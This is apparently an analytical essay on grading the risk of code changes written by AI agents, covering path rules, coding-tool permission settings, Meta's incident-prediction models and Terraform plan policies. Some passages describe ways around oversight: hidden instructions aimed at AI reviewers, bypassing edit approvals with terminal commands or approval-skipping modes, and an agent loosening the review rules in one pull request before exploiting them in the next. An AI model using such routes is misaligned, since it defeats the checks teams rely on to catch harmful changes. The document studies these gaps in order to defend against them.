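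CODEOWNERS assigns reviewers instead of risk levels, so it has no levels to combine. The fax change would go to the owners of the documentation, the lockfile, the workflows and the migrations, so it would reach the right specialists but might have to wait for all of them. When one line lists several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. If the shop lists both the data team and the web team on the line for the migrations folder, a web developer can approve the removal of the fax column without the data team.

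Several mistakes in this file can stop GitHub from requesting a specialist's review, and to the author the pull request then looks the same as one that never needed it. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, and assigns nobody if the named owner doesn't exist or lacks write access. Paths are case sensitive. If two lines give different owners for the same pattern, only the later one counts. A file of 3 MB or more doesn't load at all. GitHub highlights syntax errors for anyone who opens the file, but a pattern with valid syntax can also fail. For example, `db/migrations/*` stops matching when the team starts sorting its migrations into a folder for each year.

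### Permission patterns in coding tools

Coding tools apply path rules earlier, when an agent is about to edit a file on a developer's computer. GitHub (2025) announced a VS Code setting for specifying which files an agent needs confirmation to edit. The example in Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* automatically approves all edits except those to JSON files in `.vscode` folders, which configure the editor, and to files named `.env`, which often contain passwords. Microsoft's *AI settings reference* lists the default as empty, so a team that wants those two exceptions should add them to the setting rather than assume they apply.

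The data company Snowflake documents a longer list for its coding tool in *Permission modes*. The defaults also require approval for anything in `.git` (the repository's internal records), the JavaScript manifest and lockfile, and various files that control how programs are built.

Claude Code has a list of protected paths, which Anthropic describes as holding repository state and the tool's own configuration. They include `.git`, `.vscode`, most of `.claude`, the startup scripts that run when a terminal opens, the file that sets where the package manager npm downloads packages, and the settings for hooks, commands that run automatically at each commit. Users can't pre-approve edits to these files in the settings. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in current versions, the agent can edit most files in its working folder without a check, but a second model reviews edits to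 protected paths.

GitHub workflows, `package.json`, lockfiles and CLAUDE.md are not on the list. Their absence looks odd given the consequence classes and how readily agents followed outdated instruction files in Xu and Wu's experiment. The list probably omits them because it mainly protects the developer's own machine during a session. A malicious startup script can run within minutes, whereas a bad workflow does nothing until someone pushes it to GitHub, and the second model checks commits and pushes for some of those dangers. The list is unsuitable as a team's rule for merging because it leaves these files out.

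These patterns are also easy to bypass, even by accident. VS Code's rules cover supported editing tools, but an agent can change the same file with a terminal command. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that requiring approval for sensitive edits doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools. Users can also turn off the approval prompts. VS Code's "Allow all" level skips them, and Microsoft notes that sessions in a separate worktree (a second working copy of the repository) always run at that level. Claude Code has a mode that skips approval even for edits to protected paths.

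A harmless-looking path can also lead to a protected file through a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another path. Claude Code follows these links and asks the user when an edit reaches a protected path that the agent didn't name.

### Approval by file extension

WordPress VIP, a hosting service for large WordPress sites, uses file names to decide which pull requests can skip a reviewer. WordPress VIP's *Auto approvals* says its bot approves a change if a set of conditions covers everything in it. One condition is that the files contain no PHP or JavaScript, which the bot judges by file extension. The approved extensions include .css, .md and .png, but also .json, .ini, .yml, .csv and .gz. SVG images need a clean scan because they can contain scripts. If a later commit adds something that doesn't qualify, the bot withdraws its approval.

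One uncovered file prevents approval, so this is a highest-class rule with two levels. The bot would not approve the fax change, because .sql isn't on the list. If the agent moved the migration to a separate pull request, the bot would approve the rest, and nobody would have to look at the removed test step. The documentation page ends in .md, the lockfile in .json and the workflow in .yml, which are all on the list.

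The extensions make some sense for a bot built to guard against bad PHP or JavaScript on a website. But a lockfile determines which JavaScript the site installs, even though it contains none itself. A .gz extension shows that a file is compressed but not what is inside. In WordPress, a comment at the top of a theme's stylesheet names the parent theme it builds on, so editing that comment can break the whole site.

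### The case for paths

Despite these gaps, path rules are a good place to start. A computer can match four file names against five patterns in far less than a second, so a team can grade every commit. A new company with no incident records can write its first rules in an afternoon.

Path rules always give the same list of files the same grade, and an author can work out that grade before writing any code. The grades are also easy to audit. On GitHub, hovering over a file's ownership icon shows who owns it and which line of CODEOWNERS assigned them. If the rules miss a dangerous change, the team can find the faulty line and correct it, which is much harder with a statistical model.

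A path rule doesn't depend on a model's judgement. If an agent describes its migration as a "routine cleanup", the rule still grades it high-risk. A hidden instruction in the code telling an AI reviewer to approve the change has no effect on pattern matching. This matters more as agents write both the changes and the descriptions, since an agent can be confidently wrong about what its change does. To find out whether path rules catch most harmful changes, a team still has to compare its grades with its incidents.

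### False alarms

Fixing a typo in a comment in the login code almost never harms anyone, but the path rule sends the change to the security team. Suppose 150 of the shop's 1,000 weekly changes touch a high path, and 60 of those alter only comments or spacing. At 10 minutes each, reviewers spend 10 hours a week on those 60. The bigger problem may be that reviewers get used to approving changes from that queue, and then approve the fax column change out of habit.

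WordPress VIP's bot deals with this by looking inside PHP files and approving edits that change only comments or white space. This works because a program can reliably separate PHP comments from code. However, many security scanners let programmers switch off a warning by writing a special comment next to a line, so a team that exempts comments should leave those special ones out of the exemption.

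### Data that acts as code

Missing a dangerous change is worse than flagging a safe one. Two of the best-documented outages of recent years began with files that most people would call data, though neither of the companies involved attributed its outage to an AI agent.

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one fault can crash the whole computer. The company updates Falcon with new versions of the program and with small content files that describe suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) calls the content files "configuration data" and states that they aren't code.

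In February 2024, a new version of CrowdStrike's Falcon introduced a template for content files with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare them with. This did no harm for months, because every content file had a wildcard in the 21st field, so Falcon never read a 21st value. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file with a real condition in that field. Falcon tried to read the missing value, read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. The program that validated content files had passed the file because it also expected 21 values. CrowdStrike didn't stage the release, which crashed millions of Windows devices, The Hacker News (2024) reports. About 99% of the Windows machines were back online by 29 July.

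A path rule might never have graded this file, because engineers at CrowdStrike define such conditions through a user interface and there may have been no pull request. If the files had been in an ordinary repository, a team could easily have classed them as content and given them a low grade, because they are designed to change often without changes to the program. But they would rank near the top on the six tests from the classes above, because they affect how a program in the kernel behaves, take effect on arrival and reach customers everywhere, and withdrawing one doesn't restore a computer that has already crashed.

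A high grade probably wouldn't have prevented the crash if it had only required review. The new file looked like earlier ones that had worked, and the reviewer would have had to compare the template's definition with the program's source code to notice that the definition had 21 fields and the code had 20. Any sensible path rule would have graded the February change to the program high, but CrowdStrike reports that the mismatch got past several layers of validation and testing. A high grade would have helped if it had required a staged rollout. The measures CrowdStrike added afterwards include staged rollouts and a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list.

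Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that involved an automatically generated file. Its bot-detection system reads this "feature file", which lists the traits a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and each new version went to the whole network. That morning, engineers changed some database permissions so that users could see the details of more tables. The query didn't specify which database to read, so it began to return duplicate rows, and the file more than doubled in length. The traffic software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When the longer file exceeded the limit, the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Core traffic was largely back to normal after about three hours.

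No path rule for pull requests would have applied to the feature file, because nobody proposed the file in a pull request. A system that did grade it would have had 288 new versions to grade every day, far too many for people to read. The permissions change is a better candidate for a path rule. If it was in a file, a rule could have correctly graded it high. But the reviewer would have needed to know that another system's query relied on the old permissions. The shop's reviewer lacked the same kind of knowledge about the accounting script.

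*The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's survey of recent outages, draws a useful distinction between the trigger and the defect. Data or configuration triggered both of these crashes, but each also required an existing defect in ordinary code that only certain input would expose. A path rule could therefore flag the defective code when it merges, but could flag the trigger only if that also passes through the repository.

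Cloudflare responded by extending its controls to the triggers. Its software releases already went first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, while configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds. On 5 December 2025, another configuration change stopped traffic for 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare promised to roll out configuration gradually, as it did software. When it completed that work in 2026, it had a system that releases data files and control flags step by step and reverses them if something fails. The traffic software now also keeps using the old feature file if it can't read the new one.

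Cloudflare also argues that its new coding rules, which AI reviewers enforce, would have stopped the faulty code behind both outages from merging. One rule bans a command that makes a program crash on an unexpected value. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, but it is plausible because the code that crashed contained the banned command. A path rule could only have sent the code to a reviewer, who might have missed the command.

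A team writing path rules should classify a data file by the program that reads it. For example, a spreadsheet of prices should get the same grade as the checkout code that charges them. If such a file reaches customers without a pull request, it needs its own validation and a gradual rollout, because path rules won't apply to it.

### Patterns that go stale, and files that don't fit

Path patterns don't update when the repository changes. Suppose an agent tidies the shop's folders and moves `db/migrations` to `storage/schema`. That pull request still gets a high grade, because it deletes files at the old path. The next migration appears only at the new path, so it matches only the catch-all line and gets a medium grade. The rules produce no error message, because a pattern that matches no files is still valid.

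A daily automated check catches much of this by confirming that every pattern still matches at least one file and listing the files that only the catch-all line covers. It can't detect a pattern that still matches a few old files but misses the new ones. To find those patterns, the team could regrade its last 50 migrations with the current rules and see whether any get a lower grade than before.

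Some files mix roles, so no single grade suits them. The JavaScript manifest `package.json`, for example, lists packages, describes the project and sometimes contains commands that run during installation. Changing the description is as harmless as editing a help page, but a new installation command can run on every developer's machine. The team can grade the whole file by its most dangerous part and accept the false alarms, or move the dangerous parts into separate files where the format allows it. Otherwise, the team needs a program or a model that reads the edit.

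Generated files cause a different problem. A package manager writes the lockfile, and one new library can change thousands of lines that nobody will read. An agent can also edit a lockfile directly, for example to point a familiar package name at a different download address, so it is risky to grade these files low just because no person wrote them. A better check is to generate the file again from its source and compare the two versions. If they match, reviewers can concentrate on the manifest that produced it. This works less well for files built from live data, as Cloudflare's was, because generating the file again can reproduce the same fault, and the two versions would still match. Cloudflare plans to check its own generated files as strictly as user input. A limit on the number of features, enforced before the file went out, would have been enough to stop the faulty file in November.

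### The usual repairs

Most of the silent failures come from giving unfamiliar files a lenient grade. The shop's catch-all line should therefore grade files high, like the medical standard's default for unclassified software, with a separate line that grades ordinary application code medium. After the migrations folder moves, new migrations are then graded high by default, and the stale pattern does no harm. Each new type of file will cause false alarms until the team adds a line for it. WordPress VIP's bot has the right default, because it approves only what its conditions cover, but those conditions cover too much.

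Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* documents a product that combines path rules with a model's judgement. Teams put policy files in their folders, and the policy closest to a changed file takes priority. If it isn't clear which policy is more specific, the product follows the stricter one and avoids automatic approval.

The rules also need protection from the changes they grade. Suppose the agent's pull request contains the fax migration and deletes the line that grades migrations high. If the program reads the rules from the agent's branch, that line is already gone and the migration gets the default grade. GitHub avoids this by reading CODEOWNERS from the base branch, which is the branch the pull request would merge into, usually main. Cursor does the same when a change edits a policy, and requires human review if it can't determine the earlier version.

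Reading the rules from the main branch prevents an agent from loosening them and benefiting in the same pull request, but the agent can still do it with two. It could first propose only the edit to the rules, as a small change to a text file, and propose the migration the next day under the new rules. The rules file therefore belongs in the highest class, and GitHub recommends giving CODEOWNERS its own owner for this reason. The workflow that runs the grading program belongs there too, because protecting the list of patterns does little if an agent can delete the step that reads it.

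## What predicted harmful changes before agents wrote much of the code?

Meta used its own incidents to compare its experts' path rules with two statistical scores. When each method held back the same share of changes, the rules caught the fewest of the changes that later caused incidents. People wrote most of those changes, so the result may not carry over to agents. The two scores come from a line of research that began with telephone equipment.

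### From telephone switches to neural networks

In 2000, Audris Mockus and David Weiss published a model that estimated how likely a requested change to a large telephone switch's software was to introduce a defect. The model used the number of subsystems and files the change touched, the lines it added and the programmer's experience. Mockus is also first author on the Meta study.

In 2013, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, extended the approach to 11 projects with more than 250,000 changes. They used 14 factors in five groups: how widely a change is spread, its size, whether it fixes an earlier defect, the history of its files and the author's experience. One measure of spread is entropy, which depends on the share pₖ of the edited lines that falls in each file k:

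H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Dividing H by its largest possible value puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that edits 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files scores 0.92, while one that edits 58, 1 and 1 lines scores 0.15. The idea is that an author who works in many places at once has more to keep track of.

In the open-source projects, an average day brought 9.4 changes, of which 1.9 introduced a defect. The model flagged 3.4 changes, and 1.3 of those were defective. It therefore held back 36% of all changes (the gating rate) and caught 67% of the defective ones (the capture rate), a little less than twice as many as holding back the same number of changes at random would catch.

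Kamei and colleagues also considered what would happen if reviewers had time to read only 20% of all edited lines. Reviewers who started with the changes most likely to be defective would have reached just 5% of the defective changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, which is worse than picking changes at random. The top-ranked changes were probably so long that they used up the 20%. When the researchers ranked changes by predicted defects per edited line instead, the same effort covered 35% of the defective changes.

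Later researchers trained neural networks on the text of the change. *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested two of these networks on 310,370 changes from six open-source projects, against a simple model whose only input was the number of lines added. It compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen defective change above a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The simple model averaged 0.725 and the networks about 0.706, and the simple model beat both networks on four of the six projects. One network improved when Zeng and colleagues replaced the code in each changed file with a fixed label, which left it little to learn from the code except how many files had changed.

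Reading a change may still be useful. *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024) found that the two best single models were a simple model and an improved neural network. The network improved on its predecessor by marking which lines were added and which were deleted, and by using a better method to choose among its saved versions. Some of the 2021 result therefore reflects weak networks, and all of these networks predate language models that can follow a program's logic.

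The labels in most of these studies are also a problem. They come from a method called SZZ, which searches the history for bug fixes and labels as defective whichever change last touched the lines each fix altered. In the data that Zeng and colleagues used, between 9% and 41% of each project's changes are labelled defective. Most of those defects presumably did little damage, yet they count as much as one that loses a database. SZZ may also make size look like a better predictor than it is, because a later fix is more likely to touch a line from a change that added 1,000 lines than from a change that added one.

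The same study describes a harmful exception to the rule that small changes are safe. A developer of the code review tool Gerrit replaced a database request with a value the program already had. In some cases that value held only part of the data, and nobody noticed for two years. The defect was in one line, so a score based on added lines would have ranked the change near the bottom for risk, along with the shop's fax migration.

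### Linking incidents to their triggers

Meta had better labels. A company-wide system tracks every production incident, and part of resolving an incident is to find and record its trigger. The trigger may be one change or several, or it may have nothing to do with software, as when hardware fails. Mockus and colleagues linked these triggers to records of who wrote and reviewed each change, which files it touched and what those files were like when it landed. They knew of only one earlier publication in which the developers had labelled the harmful changes themselves, the telephone study from 2000. (One of the 11 projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, also a telephone switch, had causes identified by hand too.)

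These labels record only what set off an incident. For outages like those at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, they would list the data or configuration but leave out the older defect in the code.

### Expert paths

Meta's first method restricted changes to certain paths in the codebase during code freezes. The manager of each area of the codebase named an expert, who listed the paths where changes seemed most likely to cause an incident. Engineers could not land changes to some of these paths. For others, they had to give a written reason and sometimes get the expert's approval.

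The experts couldn't grade every file in a codebase that size, so they worked with whole folders, typically using patterns. But a folder can contain both risky and harmless files. The managers would also have needed a new list each time they wanted to hold back a different share of changes, such as 10% on a quiet weekend and half during a major event.

### The file-history score

The second method estimates the chance that a file will be part of a change that causes an incident. It uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. In words, the formula for a file is:

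log-odds of an incident = constant + a × (an earlier change to this file caused an incident) + b × (number of past changes) + c × (the file belongs to a core team) + d × (share of its lines that tests run) + e × (lines of code in the file)

The two yes-or-no facts count as 1 or 0. The other three count as their logarithms, so going from 100 lines to 200 matters about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A core team is one whose organisation provides critical online services to most other parts of the company. A change gets the highest risk among its files, as in a highest-class rule, except that each file has a probability instead of a class.

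Meta didn't publish its weights, so the ones below are invented. They show how the formula would score two files in the shop. The checkout file has caused an incident and changed 99 times. It has 1,200 lines, and tests run 80% of them. The fax migration is a new file with one line. Both files belong to teams that the whole shop depends on.

| Term | Weight | Checkout file | Fax migration |
|---|---|---|---|
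| Constant | | −8.00 | −8.00 |
| Earlier incident | 2.0 | +2.00 | 0 |
| Past changes | 0.1 | +0.46 | 0 |
| Core team | 1.0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Test coverage | −0.1 | −0.44 | 0 |
| Lines of code | 0.3 | +2.13 | +0.21 |
| Total log-odds | | −2.85 | −6.79 |
| Probability | | 5.5% | 0.11% |

The checkout file's risk score is about 50 times the migration's. The migration scores low mostly because it has no history, and that will be true of every migration in a project that writes each one as a new file. Giving a new file its folder's incident record would partly fix this, although Meta's published formula uses only the file's own record.

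The formula also treats past incidents crudely. If a change that causes an incident touches 40 files, the formula permanently marks all 40, including any that had nothing to do with the failure. Even so, this mark was the strongest predictor.

### The change-level score

The third method uses the same kind of regression on the whole change, with 14 facts instead of five. In words:

log-odds of an incident = constant + a weighted sum of these facts:

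- whether any of the files was part of an earlier change that caused an incident, and whether any belongs to a core team
- how many files the change touches, whether it creates all of them, and whether all of them are less than three months old
- the size of the files, their highest complexity and their highest test coverage
- how many reviewers the change has, how long its test plan is and how much time passed before it landed
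- how often the author has changed these files before, and how central the author and the files are in the network that links people, changes and code

Mockus and colleagues fitted the models on a year of changes and tested them on a separate six months. They began with about 20 candidate facts and eventually tried almost 100, but the best models used only about 15 at a time, because so many of the facts measure nearly the same thing. For example, the complexity of a file and its length had a correlation of 0.96. The researchers also tried deep learning and couldn't improve on the simple regressions. (Meta has since built scores from language models that read the change.)

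The table shows how much the main facts contributed to each model. The sign shows whether a fact raises or lowers the estimated risk, and the number, called deviance, shows how much the fact improves the model's fit. The numbers are comparable only within a column, because one model describes files and the other describes changes.

| Predictor | File-history score | Change-level score |
|---|---|---|
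| Earlier incident | + 60,000 | + 488 |
| Core team | + 15,000 | + 91 |
| Lines of code | + 3,200 | + 80 |
| Test coverage | − 650 | + 29 |
| Past changes to the file | + 51 | not used |
| Number of files | not used | + 24 |
| Number of reviewers | not used | + 18 |
| All files recent | not used | − 17 |
| Time before landing | not used | + 10 |

The six other facts in the change-level score each contributed 5 or less. One of them, how central the files are in the network of calls between pieces of code, resembles the count of dependent modules that makes up half of *Assay*'s formula. At Meta, centrality added almost nothing once the other facts were in the model. This is some evidence against counting dependents to predict whether an incident will happen. However, *Assay* uses the count to estimate the damage, which Meta's models don't attempt.

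The paper is inconsistent about some of these facts. It defines the third fact in the change-level score as the total length of the modified files, but its discussion of the results treats it as the number of lines edited, which is very different for a one-line edit to a long file. The summary also ranks reviewers and the number of files next in importance after earlier incidents, but in the table of results, core ownership and lines of code have far more weight than either.

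Changes with more reviewers get higher risk scores, as do changes to well-tested code. Reviews and tests presumably don't cause incidents. Mockus and colleagues explain that experienced engineers often sense which changes are dangerous and check them more carefully, but some still fail. The model doesn't measure that intuition, so it associates the extra checking with the failures. For the same reason, the lower risk scores of untested files don't justify deleting tests.

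This was a problem because engineers wanted to know why the tool had stopped their change, and "too many reviewers" didn't help them. Because many of the facts overlap, Meta could replace such facts with others that predicted about as well and that engineers could sensibly act on. Early on, engineers also asked Meta to stop gating changes that only edited comments, a false alarm that path rules also produce.

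### The comparison at an equal gating rate

The experts' paths covered 27.3% of changes in the historical data. Mockus and colleagues set the thresholds of the two scores so that each would also gate 27.3% of changes, then counted the incidents triggered by gated changes. The last column applies the results to the shop's week of 1,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, with 273 held back.

| Method | Incidents captured | Odds of capture | Harmful changes held back in the shop |
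|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.3% | 0.38 | 5 |
| Expert paths | 38.5% | 0.63 | 8 |
| File-history score | 56.0% | 1.27 | 11 |
| Change-level score | 60.8% | 1.55 | 12 |

The paper also gives the expert figure as 38%. The odds of capture are the share captured divided by the share missed, for example 56 ÷ 44 = 1.27. The odds ratio, which is one method's odds divided by another's, is about 2.0 for the file-history score and 2.5 for the change-level score when each is compared with expert paths. It is about 1.2 for the change-level score compared with the file-history score.

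The abstract restates these ratios as a claim that Meta could "un-freeze" 2 and 2.5 times more changes, which can't be literally true. Expert paths already let 72.7% of changes through, so even releasing every change would let through only 1.4 times as many. The ratios are about catching incidents, and they make the difference in capture rates sound larger than it is, since 56% is only about one and a half times 38.5%.

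Most of the improvement came from replacing the experts' folders with file records. Moving from file records to 14 facts about the whole change gained another 4.8 percentage points. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, so it is hard to tell how reliable that gain is. If the test period had 100 incidents, the gain would be about five incidents, which could easily be luck, but with 1,000 it would be harder to dismiss.

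The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the experts. They had to name paths in every area that took part, including areas that rarely cause trouble, while the score-based method could use the whole budget where the incidents were. If people already took more care with the listed paths, fewer incidents would have happened there. Capture rates also don't measure the size of the harm, so an expert who lists the payment records to prevent one rare disaster gets no extra credit. Meta's result is therefore good evidence that file records predict incidents better than experts' folders do, but it doesn't show which method prevents more damage.

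### Small review budgets

The ranking in the table holds at a gating rate of 27.3% but changes at lower rates. Up to about 20%, the file-history score captured at least as many incidents as the change-level score. Mockus and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a tiny fraction of files accounts for most incidents. A team that gates few changes can fill its quota with edits to those files. Once it has gated them all, it has to choose among edits to files with cleaner records, and then facts about the change itself become useful.

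Many teams will give extra scrutiny to only a small share of changes. Meta's workflow assigns an extra reviewer to the riskiest 5%, and the shop's reviewers could closely read only about 3% after agents increased its output. At these rates, a team with good incident records would probably lose little by starting with the five facts in the file-history score, which are easy to compute in advance.

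A team also needs enough incident records. Meta had years of incidents with named triggers, drawn from the work of tens of thousands of developers. A company with six incidents a year would take a long time to learn which of its files are dangerous, and would never find out about many of them. At first, it may have no better option than path rules, even if they capture only as much as Meta's did.

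### Ownership by a core team

Ownership by a core team was the second strongest predictor in both models. Of the facts Meta used, it comes closest to what a file controls, because it depends on whether other parts of the company need the owner's services. A path rule could capture it by listing the folders that belong to core teams. The two scores that beat the experts' paths both combined a fact about location with a record of what had gone wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that location has little to do with risk.

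Core ownership may predict incidents partly because Meta counts a bug as an incident only if it is serious enough. The same mistake is much more likely to become a recorded incident in a service that every product uses than in an internal tool for booking meeting rooms, even if the programmers are equally careful and the code is equally good. If so, the model's estimate of how likely an incident is also partly reflects how serious the consequences of a bug would be.

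The measure is also coarse. It groups a core team's README with its database migrations, and it leaves out teams with a small but dangerous set of files, such as the payroll team. Meta didn't test finer classes like lockfiles, CI configuration or login code. Its results make it plausible that such classes would help predict harmful changes beyond what a file's record shows, but we can't estimate how much from a single yes-or-no fact about ownership.

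### A bank's rules against its records

*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) is a second comparison of human rules with statistical models. It covers about 175,000 changes that the Dutch bank ING deployed between November 2022 and October 2023. About 2.4% of them caused a high-priority incident. The changes were to IT systems in general, and included routine patches and certificate renewals as well as new code.

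ING's existing rules score each change from 0 to 100. The score combines signs that the change may fail, such as its complexity and the incident history, with signs of how much damage a failure would do, such as how easily staff could recover and how confidential the data is. In the test, the rules had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Three machine-learning models trained on past changes reached 0.61, 0.67 and 0.71.

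This agrees with Meta's result and has a similar weakness. ING's rules are meant to measure damage as well as likelihood, but the AUC only measures how well their scores separate changes that cause high-priority incidents from the rest. A change to a vital system that almost never fails should arguably get a high score, but each such score lowers the AUC.

Kapel and colleagues preferred the model with an AUC of 0.67 because it had the highest "weighted recall", 91% against 56% for the rules. Weighted recall averages the share of harmful changes that the model flags with the share of harmless changes that it doesn't flag, weighting each by its number of cases. Harmless changes are so common that a model that flagged nothing, and so caught no harmful changes, would score around 90% or higher. The AUCs are a better guide, and they show a modest improvement.

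The most influential inputs to that model were the written description of the change, the name of the item it would alter, and the team responsible. The item's name is again a fact about what the change touches. Most factors in the bank's own rules, including the confidentiality rating, had little influence, but the availability rating was among the top 15 inputs. A plausible reason for the difference is that most recorded incidents are service interruptions, which leaks of confidential data don't cause.

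### The 2023 deployments

Meta used both of its scores in real freezes. In July 2023, it used the file-history score to gate 26% of changes during three days of record traffic. Engineers landed about a third of those anyway by choosing an approved reason, and a few more by asking for permission, so about 17% of all changes had to wait until the three days were over. Mockus and colleagues report no incidents, though elsewhere in the paper they say there were no major ones.

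The change-level score was in use over the winter holidays, from mid-November 2023 into January. It gated 16% of changes. Engineers landed 5.7% of all changes despite the warning, after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, 42% more changes landed and there were 52% fewer incidents.

In July, Meta used file history at a gating rate above 20%, although the change-level score did better at such rates in the historical test. In winter, it used the change-level score at a rate below 20%, where file history had done at least as well in that test. This happened because of the order in which the scores were ready. The production versions may also have differed from the published ones.

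These results show that a company can use such scores on live changes and keep most of its engineers working. They are much weaker evidence that the scores prevented incidents, because there was no comparison group and nobody knows how many incidents would have occurred during the three days in July without gating. The delayed changes could also have caused incidents after the freeze, which the July figures don't cover. Delay is sometimes the whole purpose of a freeze, since weekend freezes, according to Mockus and colleagues, mainly move incidents to weekdays, when engineers are at work.

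The published score can't explain the whole winter improvement. With 42% more changes and 52% fewer incidents, incidents per landed change fell by about two thirds (0.48 ÷ 1.42 = 0.34). In the historical test, the score captured 60.8% of incidents when it gated 27.3% of changes, so it should capture at most that many when it gates 16%. Even if it captured 60.8%, every change landed as an exception was harmless, and the previous winter had no gating, about 90% of changes would land and cause 39.2% of the incidents, so the rate per landed change would fall by 56%. The actual fall was larger, even though the previous winter had a freeze.

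Perhaps the production score was much better than the published one, or the warnings made engineers more careful with changes that they landed anyway. But testing, staffing and products can all change in a year. A company is also most likely to overhaul its code freezes after a bad winter, and the next winter would probably have been better anyway. To separate these causes, Meta would have had to apply the score to a randomly chosen subset of changes. Mockus and colleagues point out that such experiments are rare in this field because a serious incident can do too much damage.

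The cost of handling incidents fell by 47%, slightly less than the number of incidents, so the average incident cost about 10% more to handle than in the previous winter. The difference is small and could be chance, but one would also expect it from a score that treats every incident as equally bad.

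## Can a program work out what a change will do?

Effect analysis uses fixed rules, not a language model, to compute what an edit will do from the edit itself and, often, the current state of the system it applies to. It doesn't need a record of past failures, unlike Meta's scores, which rate a brand-new migration low because it has none. Effect analysis works best for infrastructure, because the tool that applies the files can also preview what it will do.

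### Infrastructure plans

Terraform calls this preview a plan. *terraform plan command*, a documentation page from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, explains that Terraform reads the current state of the existing resources, compares it with the files, and proposes the actions that would make the resources match the files. Another program can read the plan as structured data. In HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, each resource has an entry with its type, its address, the planned actions and sometimes a reason, for example that the provider can't make the change without replacing the object. For the two one-word edits to the shop's database file, the plan would list the new cost label as an update and the change to the fixed setting as a deletion plus a creation.

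Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, a tutorial for a free program that checks data against written rules, turns such a plan into a score. It counts the deletions, creations and modifications of each type of resource, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results:

| Resource type | Delete | Create | Modify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-scaling group (servers that grow and shrink in number with demand) | 100 | 10 | 1 |
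| Single server | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The policy approves a plan automatically if its score is under 30 and it changes nothing in IAM, Amazon's system of accounts and permissions. The tutorial's first plan creates one group, one server and a template for the group's servers. The template has no weight, so the score is 10 + 1 + 0 = 11 and the plan passes. A larger plan with three groups and one server scores 31 and fails.

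People set the limit by judgement, as they do the points in a path rule. A plugin for Buildkite, a CI service, uses nearly the same policy with a limit of 75. With the tutorial's weights, a limit of 30 stops a plan that deletes three servers, while a limit of 75 lets through one that deletes seven.

Suppose the shop's agent finds the name `db1` unhelpful and changes it to `customers` in the infrastructure file. The name is part of the resource's address, and Terraform uses addresses to match the files with what exists. According to HashiCorp's *Refactor modules*, Terraform by default treats a changed address as an instruction to destroy the existing resource and create a new one. A one-line tidy-up would therefore delete the customer database and create an empty one. To prevent this, the agent has to add a `moved` block, a few lines that record the old and new addresses. The tutorial's policy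 would score such renames as follows:

| Edit | Planned actions | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a server | Delete one, create one | 11 | Approved |
| Rename an auto-scaling group | Delete one, create one | 110 | Held |
| Rename the customer database | Delete one, create one | 0 | Approved |
| Rename the database, with a `moved` block | No deletion or creation | 0 | Approved |

The plan lists the deletion of the database, but the policy doesn't count it because only two resource types have weights. The IAM check has a similar gap, since it matches only a type called exactly `aws_iam` and misses the real types, which have longer names such as `aws_iam_role`. This is only a tutorial, and Open Policy Agent leaves its use up to readers, but a team that copied the policy unchanged could automatically approve a change that deletes its customer records. As with path rules, the safe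 default is to give unlisted types the highest weight.

Removing a `moved` block can also be dangerous. HashiCorp calls it a breaking change, because Terraform will then plan to delete the object in any installation that still has the old address. If every installation has already made the move, nothing happens. An agent asked to clear out leftover code could easily remove the block. The edit looks the same in both cases, so only a plan for each installation shows whether it would delete anything.

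### What a plan leaves out

A plan lists what Terraform will try to do, and the attempt can fail. In an account of an outage, the engineer johnoct (2026) identifies this as the root cause. Amazon's cloud enforces many of its limits, such as the maximum size of a permission policy, only when Terraform applies the plan. If Terraform has already deleted the old resource when Amazon rejects the new one, the service has neither. Qiu, Kon and colleagues, in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, also describe how files can pass the tool's own checks and still be rejected by the cloud provider.

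Plans also go out of date. If someone else changes the system between review and deployment, the effect can differ from what the reviewer saw, so HashiCorp advises checking the plan again before applying it. A team can save the reviewed plan and apply that exact file, but the file contains any passwords in clear text, so it shouldn't go in a pull request. A grading program shouldn't use the option that speeds up planning by not reading the live resources, because the plan could be incomplete or incorrect.

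The only accuracy figures for this kind of grading come from a small test of a slightly different task. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) graded drift, which is any difference between running infrastructure and the files that define it. These differences also appear in Terraform plans. The rules match patterns of resource type and attribute. They grade changes to network access and permissions as critical, changes to storage encryption and database versions as high, changes to labels as low, and anything that matches no rule as medium. Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 changes in a test environment, 8 of them relevant to security. The rules graded 17 of the 62 as high or critical, including 7 of the 8 security-relevant changes.

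That is a gating rate of 27% and a capture rate of 87.5% (the paper gives 94%, which isn't possible with eight events). Holding back 17 changes at random would catch about two of the eight. The result is hardly comparable with Meta's, even though the gating rates are almost the same, because Bhagvanthakur wrote the rules and planted the changes, and none of the changes caused an incident. The one miss was a change of runtime, the software that executes a cloud function, which got the default rating of medium.

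The rules also don't use an attribute's new value, so closing a firewall to the public gets the same grade as opening it. Bhagvanthakur leaves the use of new values for future work.

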